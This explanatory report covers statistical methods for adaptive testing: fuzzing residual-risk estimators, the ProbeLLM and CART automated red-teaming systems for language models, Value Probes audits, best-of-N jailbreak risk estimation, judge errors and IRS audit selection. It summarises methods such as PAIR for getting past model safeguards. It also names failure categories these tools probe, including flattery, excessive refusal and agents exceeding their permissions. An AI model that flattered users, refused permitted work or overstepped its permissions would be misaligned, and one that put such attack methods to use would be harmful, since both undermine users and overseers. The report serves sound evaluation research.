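Software engineers use discovery statistics in fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A fuzzer can run forever, so someone has to decide when to stop it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rain forest, where ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program to the insect's species.

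Böhme's argument was partly about dividing a budget. Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects and giving each project roughly the same time. Some projects stopped yielding anything new after a few hours, while others kept yielding new results for days. Google could use an estimate of what remained to be found in a project to decide when the service should move on.

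Even after a billion inputs, the theoretical margin of error is about 0.016 percentage points, or one in 6,000, which is too wide to assess the risks below one in a million that engineers often want to know about. The case for using the estimate therefore depends on experiments. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing continued.

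Later work found that these estimates can be much too high or much too low. When a fuzzer has found no bugs, engineers instead count the blocks of code that only one input has reached. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that inputs often reach new blocks in groups. In their example, the hundredth input enters a new part of the program and reaches about a thousand new blocks at once. The Good-Turing formula then estimates a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They correct this by counting the inputs that reached at least one block no other input had reached, which gives 0.03.

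They tested both estimators on eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours on each. To measure the true chance of reaching new code, they ran the fuzzer for another 24 hours and counted the inputs that reached new code. The table shows four of the results, given as the number of minutes before each method would have stopped the fuzzer.

| Program | Threshold for stopping | True chance fell below it | Lee and Böhme's estimator | Good-Turing |
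|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 356 |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 92 | 355 |
| zlib | 1 in 10 million | 241 | 551 | 693 |
| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 567 | 781 |

Across all the programs, the new estimator's error in stopping time was about a seventh of Good-Turing's. Both estimators did badly on libpcap, where discoveries were extremely rare. Most newly reached code contains no bug, so the chance of reaching new code overstates the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with real bugs, the new estimator's average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk.

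These errors overstate the risk, which wastes time but is safe. The opposite error occurs when the fuzzer learns from its results. Most modern fuzzers are "greybox": they save inputs that reach new code and alter them to make more inputs. The chance of finding a particular bug then rises during the search, and the inputs are no longer drawn from one fixed distribution. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts these estimators might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicate.

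Corrected estimators exist but are still imprecise. In Lee and Böhme's greybox tests, an estimator that used only the data since the last saved input was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, while their own was too high by a factor of about 33.

This matters for AI audits because many automated red-teaming methods also build new prompts from those that have worked. Good-UCB's estimates remain valid however often it switches between sources, provided that each source keeps drawing from the same distribution. A source that improves as it learns breaks this condition, and the number of defects seen exactly once may then make the system look safer than it is.

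Researchers have not settled on a stopping rule for greybox fuzzing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* gives one simple policy as an example: stop when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Another proposal is to wait until the number of blocks seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice before estimating how much code the fuzzer can reach.

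*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for testing this second rule, published before the experiments were run. The tests will use artificial programs in which every block is reachable, because nobody knows how many blocks are reachable in real software. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes artificial benchmarks for the same reason.

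Another recent paper, *Raise or Check?* (2026), estimates how likely each day's changes to a project are to introduce a vulnerability, partly from the fuzzer's own results, and assigns extra fuzzing to the riskiest days. Its data cover 15 projects, 15,210 project-days and 968 vulnerability reports. In simulations with a limited budget, the best of five strategies needed about 92 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, significantly fewer than strategies that ignored the predictions.

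All these estimates apply only to what the fuzzer tests, so a low estimated risk for the libraries it covers gives no information about one it doesn't. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a library that OSS-Fuzz did not cover, although two document viewers, Evince and Papers, included it by default and millions of systems had it installed.

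## How ProbeLLM and CART choose the next test of a language model

A fuzzer can run billions of inputs and detect crashes automatically. Testing a language model takes more work because someone has to write sensible questions and judge the answers. *ProbeLLM* uses a second language model for both tasks and a version of UCT to choose which earlier question to build on next.

### Two trees of questions

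In the audit tree described at the start, the branches were failure modes and narrower versions of them. In ProbeLLM, each node is a single question that the tested model has already answered, and its branches are new questions derived from it. The search begins with questions from an existing benchmark that the model got wrong, and places them in two trees:

- The "Macro" tree looks for new topics. The system groups the earlier questions by similarity, picks a typical question from each group, and tells the question-writing model to write about something different from all of them.
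- The "Micro" tree looks for variations on a known failure. The question-writing model changes details of an earlier question, such as a name, but keeps the topic.

Each round first chooses a tree by a UCB rule and then moves down it. At every step it takes the question with the highest value of

failure rate + β√(ln N / n)

The failure rate is the share of failures among the tests derived from that question, n is the number of those tests, N is the same count for the question above it, and β sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a question that has room for another branch, the question-writing model adds a question below it. The result updates the counts on the path back to the root, as in UCT.

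Every question must have an answer that the system can verify. The question-writing model can search the web and run Python code to work out a reference answer, and a judge model compares the tested model's answer with it. This requirement reduces disputes about what counts as a failure but leaves out open-ended behaviour such as flattery or bad advice.

After the search, the system sorts the failures into modes. A language model describes each error, and a clustering algorithm groups failures whose questions and errors are similar, leaving isolated ones unassigned. A language model then describes each group, using a few typical failures and some borderline ones paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. In one of these modes, the tested model gave a library database a separate table of authors but also kept the author's name in the table of books, so correcting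 a name in one table would leave the other out of date.

### Results on 12 models

ProbeLLM tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of five benchmarks, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions and judge the answers. The benchmarks cover academic subjects (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python programs (MBPP), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models' error rates ranged from 31% to 90%.

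The developers also ran two earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. AutoDetect identifies topics on which a model does badly and writes harder questions about them. PAIR is a method for getting past a model's safeguards, which the developers adapted to these benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
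|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The clustering algorithm left 37% of ProbeLLM's failures for this model unassigned, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. ProbeLLM's share ranged from 32% to 51% across the five tested models for which the developers report it.

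ProbeLLM's failures for Llama-3.1-8B formed 19 clusters, while those from the original benchmarks formed four. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the counts were 11 and two. Llama's clusters held about 240 failures in both cases, so a larger number of failures can't explain the difference. But the Micro tree produces many versions of the same question, and a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups tends to group these together. Some of the 19 clusters may be sets of similar questions rather than separate defects. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm's settings. The developers reran the clustering with different values for two of these settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster in at least one run did so in 55% to 82% of runs on average, depending on the tested model.

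The average cost stayed below $0.10 per test, so 1,000 tests would cost less than $100. The assumption of cheap samples therefore holds here.

### Did the search rule make the difference?

The comparison with AutoDetect and PAIR does not show how much UCT contributed, because the three methods also differ in how they generate tests. ProbeLLM can use web search and code, and its developers found that questions written with these tools exposed more errors than simple rewordings did. They present the comparison only as a reference because the methods have different goals.

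Changing the model that wrote the questions greatly changed the error rate, even though the search rule stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% wrong when Llama-3.3-70B did. A weaker writer may produce more faulty questions and reference answers, which would count as failures of the tested model, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Llama wrote better tests.

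The share of tests ProbeLLM gave each of its two trees had no consistent relation to the error rate. The developers see this as evidence for adaptive allocation over a fixed ratio, but the same pattern would appear if the division hardly mattered. A simple calculation suggests that the division matters little when both trees find many failures. Suppose questions from one tree fail 80% of the time and questions from the other 60%. With 100 tests, UCB1 would run about 71 on the first tree and 29 on the second, finding 74 failures, compared with 70 for an even split. Running every test on the first tree would find 80. The choice of questions within each tree could matter more. Deeper questions had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks. A useful search could produce this pattern, but so could a question writer that makes each question harder than the last.

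An experiment could settle this by keeping the same question-writing model and budget but picking the question to build on at random or in rotation. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this comparison.

The UCB rule's reward also doesn't match the developers' stated goal, which is to find as many failures as possible, counting at most m for each failure mode. If m is 5, finding 60 failures of one mode scores 5 and finding five failures in each of 12 modes scores 60, but the UCB rule rewards both equally. Good-UCB, the rule designed for power grids, would suit this goal better because it favours sources that keep producing new kinds of failure.

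ProbeLLM argues in an appendix that its search converges on the best strategy, and that the Micro tree makes the estimates less noisy, which helps with the slow convergence that Coquelin and Munos identified. But the tree Coquelin and Munos constructed has no noise, so less noisy estimates would not help there.

### Covering every risk before pursuing weaknesses

ProbeLLM's topics emerge during the search, whereas *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed list of 12 risk categories, such as invented facts, excessive refusal and agents that exceed their permissions. This is closer to the audit team's list of suspected failure modes. One model, the Challenger, writes each test, and another, the Judge, decides whether the tested model failed and how seriously.

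CART first tests every category once. After that, Thompson sampling picks the category, and every fourth test starts from an existing benchmark case. The random draws depend only on how often each category has failed, so a category with rare, severe failures gets no extra weight. The Judge's severity scores do affect the final report and the notes that the Challenger receives. The Challenger also receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five most serious ones, and must write a test that differs from them.

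The testing budget can shift quickly toward weak categories. In one run of 99 tests, the first pass of 12 found no failures, and the thirteenth test found one. Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories, which would have received about 15 between them in an even split.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, on three collections of 76, 760 and 3,254 cases. They compared CART with replaying the original prompts unchanged. CART found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score in every comparison. On the 760-case collection, GLM-5.2's failure rate was 15 percentage points higher with CART than with replay. The difference was largest for tool-using agents, where replay found almost no failures.

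These gains come from several changes combined. CART rewrites and varies the prompts, stores earlier results and chooses the category, while replay does none of this. Zhang and colleagues call for a comparison with fixed and randomly expanded test sets under equal budgets. Their failure rates describe what the search found and would not match those in everyday use, even if the tested models could not recognise a test.

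A second experiment gives a better idea of what mattered. It kept Kimi as the tested model and paired each of the seven models as Challenger with each of the seven as Judge, making 49 pairings. The table shows Kimi's failure rate with two of the Judges.

| Who wrote the tests | Gemini as Judge | Claude as Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No one (original prompts) | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 9.7% | 20.3% |
| GLM | 10.7% | 12.8% |
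| DeepSeek | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini | 22.0% | 8.1% |
| Kimi | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| Grok | 32.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT | 77.0% | 27.7% |

All 49 pairings of Challenger and Judge used the same bandit rule to choose categories. With Gemini as Judge, replacing Claude with GPT as the Challenger raised the failure rate from 9.7% to 77.0%. Across all pairings, the Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation in failure rate and the Judge for 6%. The remaining 20% depended on the particular pairing or on chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once. A team with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from a better Challenger than from a better bandit rule.

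### Comparisons that isolate the choice of tests

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) includes the kind of random control that ProbeLLM and CART lack. In its audits, an auditor model talks with the tested model to see whether it shows an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user. The search keeps four conversations open. At each of 12 turns, the auditor proposes two ways to continue each conversation, and a selection rule keeps four of the eight results.

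The experiment compared several selection rules. One picked at random, one used a judge model's forecast of where each conversation was heading, and others used a forecast computed from the tested model's internal activations. The baseline was a standard audit with the same token budget, in which the auditor decides for itself when to abandon a line of conversation and go back. Each method was run ten times for every combination of 18 behaviours and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

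Every version of the new search, including the random one, scored higher on average than the standard audit for all three model sizes. Some of the benefit therefore came from keeping several conversations open, regardless of which ones the search kept. The forecasts also helped, and the activation-based method raised the highest score per audit by about 50% over the standard audit. Because the forecasts can rise before the unwanted behaviour appears, they are a kind of near-miss signal.

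A fixed collection of tests gives an even cleaner comparison, because every rule chooses from the same questions. With 50 trials, or 6% of such a collection, a version of Thompson sampling in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* found 86.1% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a rule with perfect knowledge could have found. Uniform allocation found 24.9%. Part of this advantage comes from features of each scenario, which the rule can use before testing begins. Uniform allocation is much like round-robin testing, and by the earlier calculations UCB1 would stay close to it with so few trials, while Thompson sampling can shift sooner. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that past success rates are a good starting point, and that feedback during testing matters most when a new defence has made those rates out of date.

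### How adaptive search finds a judge's mistakes

All these searches move toward whatever the judge marks as a failure, including good answers marked down by mistake. Suppose the model fails 2% of tests in category A, and the judge assesses every answer there correctly. The model never fails in category B, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of its answers. Any bandit rule would score B as the worse category.

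| Division of 1,000 tests | Real failures found | False alarms | Share of reported failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Adaptive (135 on A, 865 on B) | 3 | 87 | 3% |

The adaptive row uses the long-run formula for KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. The adaptive search reports 90 failures and the even split reports 60, but the adaptive search finds fewer than a third as many real failures. Missed failures distort the search in the opposite direction, because a category looks safe and gets fewer tests if the judge overlooks most of its failures.

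Searching for variations makes this worse. If a reference answer is wrong, similar questions may well have the same mistake, and the Micro tree will keep returning to them. Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and considered 93.6% of the reference answers correct. In a later test, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions. If 6.4% of those reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered the affected questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be false alarms. The same people agreed with every judge model decision they reviewed, so faulty questions may be a bigger problem here than faulty comparisons.

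CART's Judge has no reference answer. To test its reliability, Zhang and colleagues took 282 cases from a run in which Kimi filled all three roles and asked six other models to review each verdict. The reviewers agreed on pass or fail 98.9% of the time and accepted the full judgement, including its reasons and scores, 97.5% of the time. Acceptance of the full judgement was only 89.7% for tests of whether a model admits uncertainty.

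This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about the cases that matter most. Kimi passed more than 80% of its tests in that pairing, and models may agree easily about answers that are plainly fine. The reviewers were all language models, which may share the same mistakes. When the seven Judges assessed Kimi's answers to the original prompts, they marked between 0% and 5.5% as failures. When GPT wrote the tests, they marked between 27.7% and 77.0%. Each Judge steered its own search, so these figures don't show which Judge was right. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding cases labelled by people, especially for ambiguous categories.

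One remedy is to choose a judge that raises few false alarms, even if it misses more failures. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) did this in *RedTWIZ* for a system that looks for malicious code in the answers of coding assistants. One candidate judge caught 98.8% of the malicious examples, but only 62.5% of the answers it flagged were malicious. They chose a judge that caught 75.0% and was correct for 88.2% of the answers it flagged, because false alarms would misdirect the planning of later tests.

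Even that judge's flags would be unreliable if failures were rare. More than half of the examples in the data were malicious, and the published figures imply that the judge flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 2% of a model's answers were malicious, about nine in ten of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

A second remedy is to use one judge to guide the search and another to score the results. Jao and Lampinen did this in the version guided by a judge's forecasts, although both judges were Claude models and could share some errors. They also measured each audit by its highest score, which a single mistake can inflate. If a judge wrongly gave a high score to 1% of replies, and these errors were independent, 62% of audits with 96 replies would contain at least one false alarm.

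Human audits can help most near the start of a search. In the example with categories A and B, a person who checked the first ten failures reported in B would find that none was real. If only confirmed failures counted toward a category's record, the search would soon return to A.

### Why related tests give less evidence

A second problem is that, even with a perfect judge, tests derived from one another tend to pass or fail together, so each new one adds less information than an unrelated question would. If a model misapplies a rule of database design, it may fail 20 questions about databases for libraries, shops and schools for the same reason.

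Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tests in each related family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 50 families of 20 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. If every family passed or failed as a whole, they would amount to just 50 tests. A perfect record would then show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of such families fail, while the rule of three gives 0.3% for 1,000 independent tests.

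The exploration bonus is also too small here, because UCB1 counts every variation as a full test. After 200 of 1,000 tests, a category's bonus is 0.26. If those 200 tests have the same family size and correlation as before, they give about as much information as 19 independent tests, for which the bonus would be 0.85. The search would therefore rely on the category's average result too early.

The recorded failure rate can also overstate how often a topic causes failures. Suppose 5% of the possible questions on a topic cause a failure, and the search finds one failure in its first 20 tests. It then writes 20 variations of that question, and 16 of them fail. The topic's recorded failure rate is now 17 in 40, or 43%. Testing variations of earlier failures changes the expected result of the next test, so UCB1's guarantee no longer applies.

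ProbeLLM's proof that the Micro tree will confirm a failure mode assumes that variations of a test fail independently. If each variation has a 20% chance of failing, ten independent variations produce at least one more failure 89% of the time, but only 20% of the time if all ten pass or fail together. CART's requirement that each test differ from recent ones should reduce this overlap but doesn't remove it. In the agent tests, one category dominated both the tests and the failures.

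A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers must also choose between repeating a prompt and trying new ones. Repeats measure one prompt's failure rate more precisely, while new prompts show how much that rate varies from prompt to prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for harmful requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They wanted to predict what share of the requests would draw a harmful answer at least once in many attempts. Their method assumes that the rates at which different requests draw harmful answers follow a Beta distribution, which they fit to a smaller number of attempts.

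The prediction for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that took each request's observed success rate as exact was off by 12.0 points. It assumes that a request that failed to draw a harmful answer in 100 attempts never will.

They then compared ways to divide a fixed budget:

| Total attempts | Requests × repeats | Average error (percentage points) |
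|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 40 × 20 | 3.46 |
| | 80 × 10 | 2.98 |
| | 159 × 5 | 3.42 |
| About 8,000 | 40 × 200 | 2.27 |
| | 80 × 100 | 2.19 |
| | 159 × 50 | 2.15 |

Feng and colleagues describe the best plan for the smaller budget as ten repeats of about 800 requests, or 8,000 attempts. This appears to be a tenfold error, because the benchmark has only 159 requests and their own figures multiply to 800 attempts. A separate simulation with 10,000 attempts and no shortage of requests does support a similar plan, since about ten repeats of 1,000 requests gave the most stable estimate of how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts.

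Their study also found that predictions were less accurate when the number of repeats varied at random between requests than when every request was repeated the average number of times. An adaptive search divides its tests unevenly too, but it does so based on earlier results, so the failure rate it records will usually be higher than the rate across all the questions.

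## How United States tax audits can both catch errors and measure them

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, audits returns to recover money from taxpayers who have paid too little. It must also estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay, which it has put at about $441 billion a year. Its ordinary audits can't supply this estimate because they target returns that look suspicious, so the IRS has also run a separate programme of random audits, at one time about 15,000 a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a single set of audits could both recover money and estimate the tax gap.

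### Correcting for the choice of cases

Suppose people use an AI system for two kinds of task. Category A makes up 10% of use and fails 20% of the time, while category B makes up 90% of use and fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. If a team spends 900 of its 1,000 audits on A, it will find about 180 failures there and two in B. The raw failure rate in its audits is then 18.2%, nearly five times the true rate.

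The team can correct this if it knows how likely each case was to get an audit. Say the system handled 100,000 cases and the team drew its audits at random within each category:

| Category | Cases | Audits | Chance of an audit | Failures found | Cases each one represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 180 | 11.1 | 2,000 |
| B | 90,000 | 100 | 0.11% | 2 | 900 | 1,800 |

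The estimate is 3,800 failures in 100,000 cases, which matches the true rate of 3.8%. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. If a case has probability p of being audited, it counts 1/p times when the team audits it and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts once.

A single estimate can still be far off. Each failure found in B adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. But 100 audits of B have a 13% chance of finding no failures, and the estimate would then be about 2%.

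UCB supplies no such probabilities. It always picks the arm with the highest index, so given the results so far, an arm's chance of selection is either one or zero. Weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection. If the arms are broad categories and the team draws cases at random within them, the team can still weight each category's average by its share of use. But those averages tend to be too low, because UCB tests a category less after a run of clean results and so is slow to correct an early average that is too low. For example, suppose a category fails half the time and the team runs a second test only if the first one fails. The recorded failure rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5% instead of the true 50%.

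Thompson sampling does choose at random, but its probabilities can be too small to use. Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate them on census data by simulating each round of selection 1,000 times. About 75% of the estimated probabilities were zero.

### When every case is its own arm

UCB1 starts by testing every arm once. The IRS can't do this, because each tax return is an arm and there are well over 100 million a year. In 2014 it audited about one in 200. Audits take up trained examiners' time, and the random ones cover almost every line of the return. The agency also has to choose its audits in yearly batches, before it knows how most of them will turn out, and it can't audit the same return twice.

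The result of one audit must therefore help to predict the results for similar returns. Henderson and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort returns by their features and predict how much extra tax an audit would find. Their model used 500 features, most of them amounts that taxpayers had entered on their returns. If an audit uncovers undeclared business income, the predictions rise for similar returns. An AI audit team could use features such as the subject of a conversation, its length and the tools that the system used. But if the model underestimates a whole group of cases, the team might never audit any of them and so never discover the mistake.

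Henderson and colleagues tested different methods of choosing returns to audit on the results of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, about 13,000 to 16,000 a year. For these audits, the IRS divides taxpayers into groups by income and tax credits and draws returns at random within each group. Because examiners had audited every return in the sample, Henderson and colleagues knew what each audit had found and could treat the sample as the whole population. Each method chose 600 returns a year from about 11,000. Audit results arrived late, so every method chose at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the test 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns.

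Their formal objective has two parts. The method should minimise

Σₜ (extra tax from the best 600 returns − extra tax from the 600 chosen) + variance of the error in the estimated average

on condition that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The first part is cumulative regret, summed over the years t. The formula doesn't settle how much revenue a more precise estimate is worth, so someone at the agency has to decide.

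### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The method that Henderson and colleagues propose, Adaptive Bin Sampling, spends most of the budget on the returns that look worst and gives every other return a known chance of an audit. With 600 audits, a year would run as follows:

1. The model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency audits the returns with the highest predictions. In the two versions that Henderson and colleagues highlight, this takes 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
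3. It turns the other predictions into scores. One option is e^(αr), where r is the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0, all returns score the same. With α at 5, a return at the top of the scale scores 148 times as much as one at the bottom.
4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are audits left, here 120, so that no bin can run out.
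5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin at random, with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
6. When the results arrive, it estimates the population average with inverse-probability weights and retrains the model on all the audits so far.

The probability that a particular return gets an audit in step 5 is

p = m × π / N

where m is the number of remaining audits, π is the chance of drawing the return's bin each time, and N is the number of returns in the bin. With three bins, the figures might look like this:

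| Bin | Returns | Chance of drawing the bin | Chance of an audit for each return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 10% | 0.15% | 667 |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 30% | 1.8% | 56 |
| High risk | 520 | 60% | 13.8% | 7 |

The 480 returns from step 2 have a weight of 1 because their selection was certain. A single large error in the low-risk bin counts 667 times, which can make the estimate swing widely from year to year. To limit this, the agency can set a minimum selection probability for every bin, which usually reduces revenue.

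### Revenue, bias and spread

The table shows the average results over the 20 repetitions. "Greedy" means always auditing the returns with the highest predictions. Bias and spread (the standard deviation of the error) are percentages of the true average.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
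| UCB | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random (estimate from the random part) | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in revenue between the five targeted methods were within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed nearly all the bias at little cost in revenue. The true average in 2014 was $1,218 per return, so the greedy method's bias would amount to about $200. (The estimates from purely random audits should have no bias at all, and the small figures in the table reflect chance.)

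The most useful baseline for Adaptive Bin Sampling is a simple mixture of random and greedy audits. With 20% of the audits chosen at random, the mixture found $38.7 million and its estimate had a spread of 29.9%. The more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more money, and its estimate had a smaller spread.

UCB's exploration bonus did not help it find more tax than the greedy method. Since individual returns have no test counts, Henderson and colleagues based the bonus on how much the trees in the forest disagreed. The trees disagreed most about high incomes, where there were fewer returns and the results varied more, so UCB audited people with higher incomes than the greedy method did. A bonus should reward uncertainty that further audits can reduce, but this one may also have rewarded variation that no number of audits would remove. The greedy method may have explored enough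 by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the returns changed from year to year. UCB performed best on the census data, which were more stable.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 26.8% for the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 21.5% for the greedy method. It fell to 10.5% when the agency chose 10% of its audits at random and used the model to estimate the average from all its audits. One reason is that the model learns from earlier years, while Adaptive Bin Sampling estimates each year's average from that year's audits alone.

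Errors in unbiased estimates tend to cancel out over time. Averaging four independent estimates would cut the 26.8% error to about 13%, but it would not remove a bias that points the same way each year. Henderson and colleagues also consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes, and federal guidance from 2018 required "statistically valid" estimates. A follow-up paper, *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), reports that a method that favours spreading the selection more widely gives a better trade-off between reward and variance, with nearly unbiased estimates.

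### Failures that auditors miss

Weighting corrects for which returns the agency audits, but not for what examiners overlook. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated from the random audits that individuals had underreported $145 billion a year in income tax. It raised this to $278 billion by estimating what its best examiners would have found. IRS officials told GAO that they could not easily check this adjustment because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

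AI auditors have an advantage here because they can give the same transcript to two reviewers and see which failures each one misses. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, a weighted estimate of 3.8% means a true rate of about 7.6%.

The IRS has since changed its random audits in a way that resembles the combined approach. The programme had shrunk from 45,000 audits for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2017. For 2021, the agency drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that a model helped define, so that every return had some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 that the model predicted would yield large amounts. GAO found that the IRS had dropped the old method before evaluating the new one. Officials expect the smaller samples to make the tax gap estimate less certain.

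In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that staff cuts will leave fewer examiners to do audits, and possibly too little data to retrain the models that select returns.

### How goals and costs shape the choice of cases

Henderson and colleagues gave each method a fixed number of audits, although some audits take much more work than others. This matters because an agency with limited staff may favour cases that are easy to examine.

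Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. To find out why, they used data from random audits of claimants to simulate different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

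| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap in audits reversed when the goal changed from finding overclaimed credits to finding underpayments of all kinds. Large overclaims often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not eligible to claim. This mistake was more common on Black taxpayers' returns, probably partly because the rules about which adult in a household may claim a child are complicated. The largest underpayments of all kinds come mostly from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and who were disproportionately not Black. Public documents describe the main IRS programme for auditing these claims as a search for people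 who don't qualify for credits.

Inaccurate predictions probably widened the gap too. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed the most and audited them, the rates would have been 2.31% and 1.23%, leaving a smaller gap.

Audits that look for overclaimed credits also cost less. The IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom examiners usually audit by mail. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting all underpayment instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then find about $10,200 instead of $6,000 and cost roughly $345 instead of $33, so the additional tax would far exceed the additional cost. But the cheap audits find about $178 per dollar of examiners' time and the expensive ones about $29, so an agency that ranks cases by return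 on cost will choose the cheap ones.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found this effect across the whole income range. Selecting audits purely for return on cost placed nearly all of them on people with lower incomes, although random audits show that people with the highest incomes underreport the most. Having the model predict how much tax a person had underreported, instead of whether the amount exceeded $200, moved audits toward high incomes and raised more revenue.

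An AI audit could develop the same bias toward easy cases. Suppose a reviewer can check an answer for invented citations in six minutes but needs three hours to review an agent's work on a large software project. If 10% of each kind of work fails, the reviewer finds one failure an hour by checking citations and one every 30 hours by reviewing software. A rule that maximises failures found per hour would never choose the software reviews unless the team counted each software failure as more than 30 times as serious. Standard UCB1 ignores review time, so the team would have to decide how to include both time and harm.

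### Finding failures and reporting a rate in an AI audit

Henderson and colleagues point out that online platforms face a similar choice. Moderators need to remove the worst posts, but the platform also needs to know how common they are. For an AI audit, the example with categories A and B shows how much precision a team gives up by concentrating on failures. The last column is the standard error of the weighted failure rate, in percentage points.

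| Audits of A / B | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 (in proportion to use) | 38 | 0.58 |
| 500 / 500 | 110 | 0.59 |
| 900 / 100 | 182 | 1.27 |
| 990 / 10 | 198 | 3.99 |

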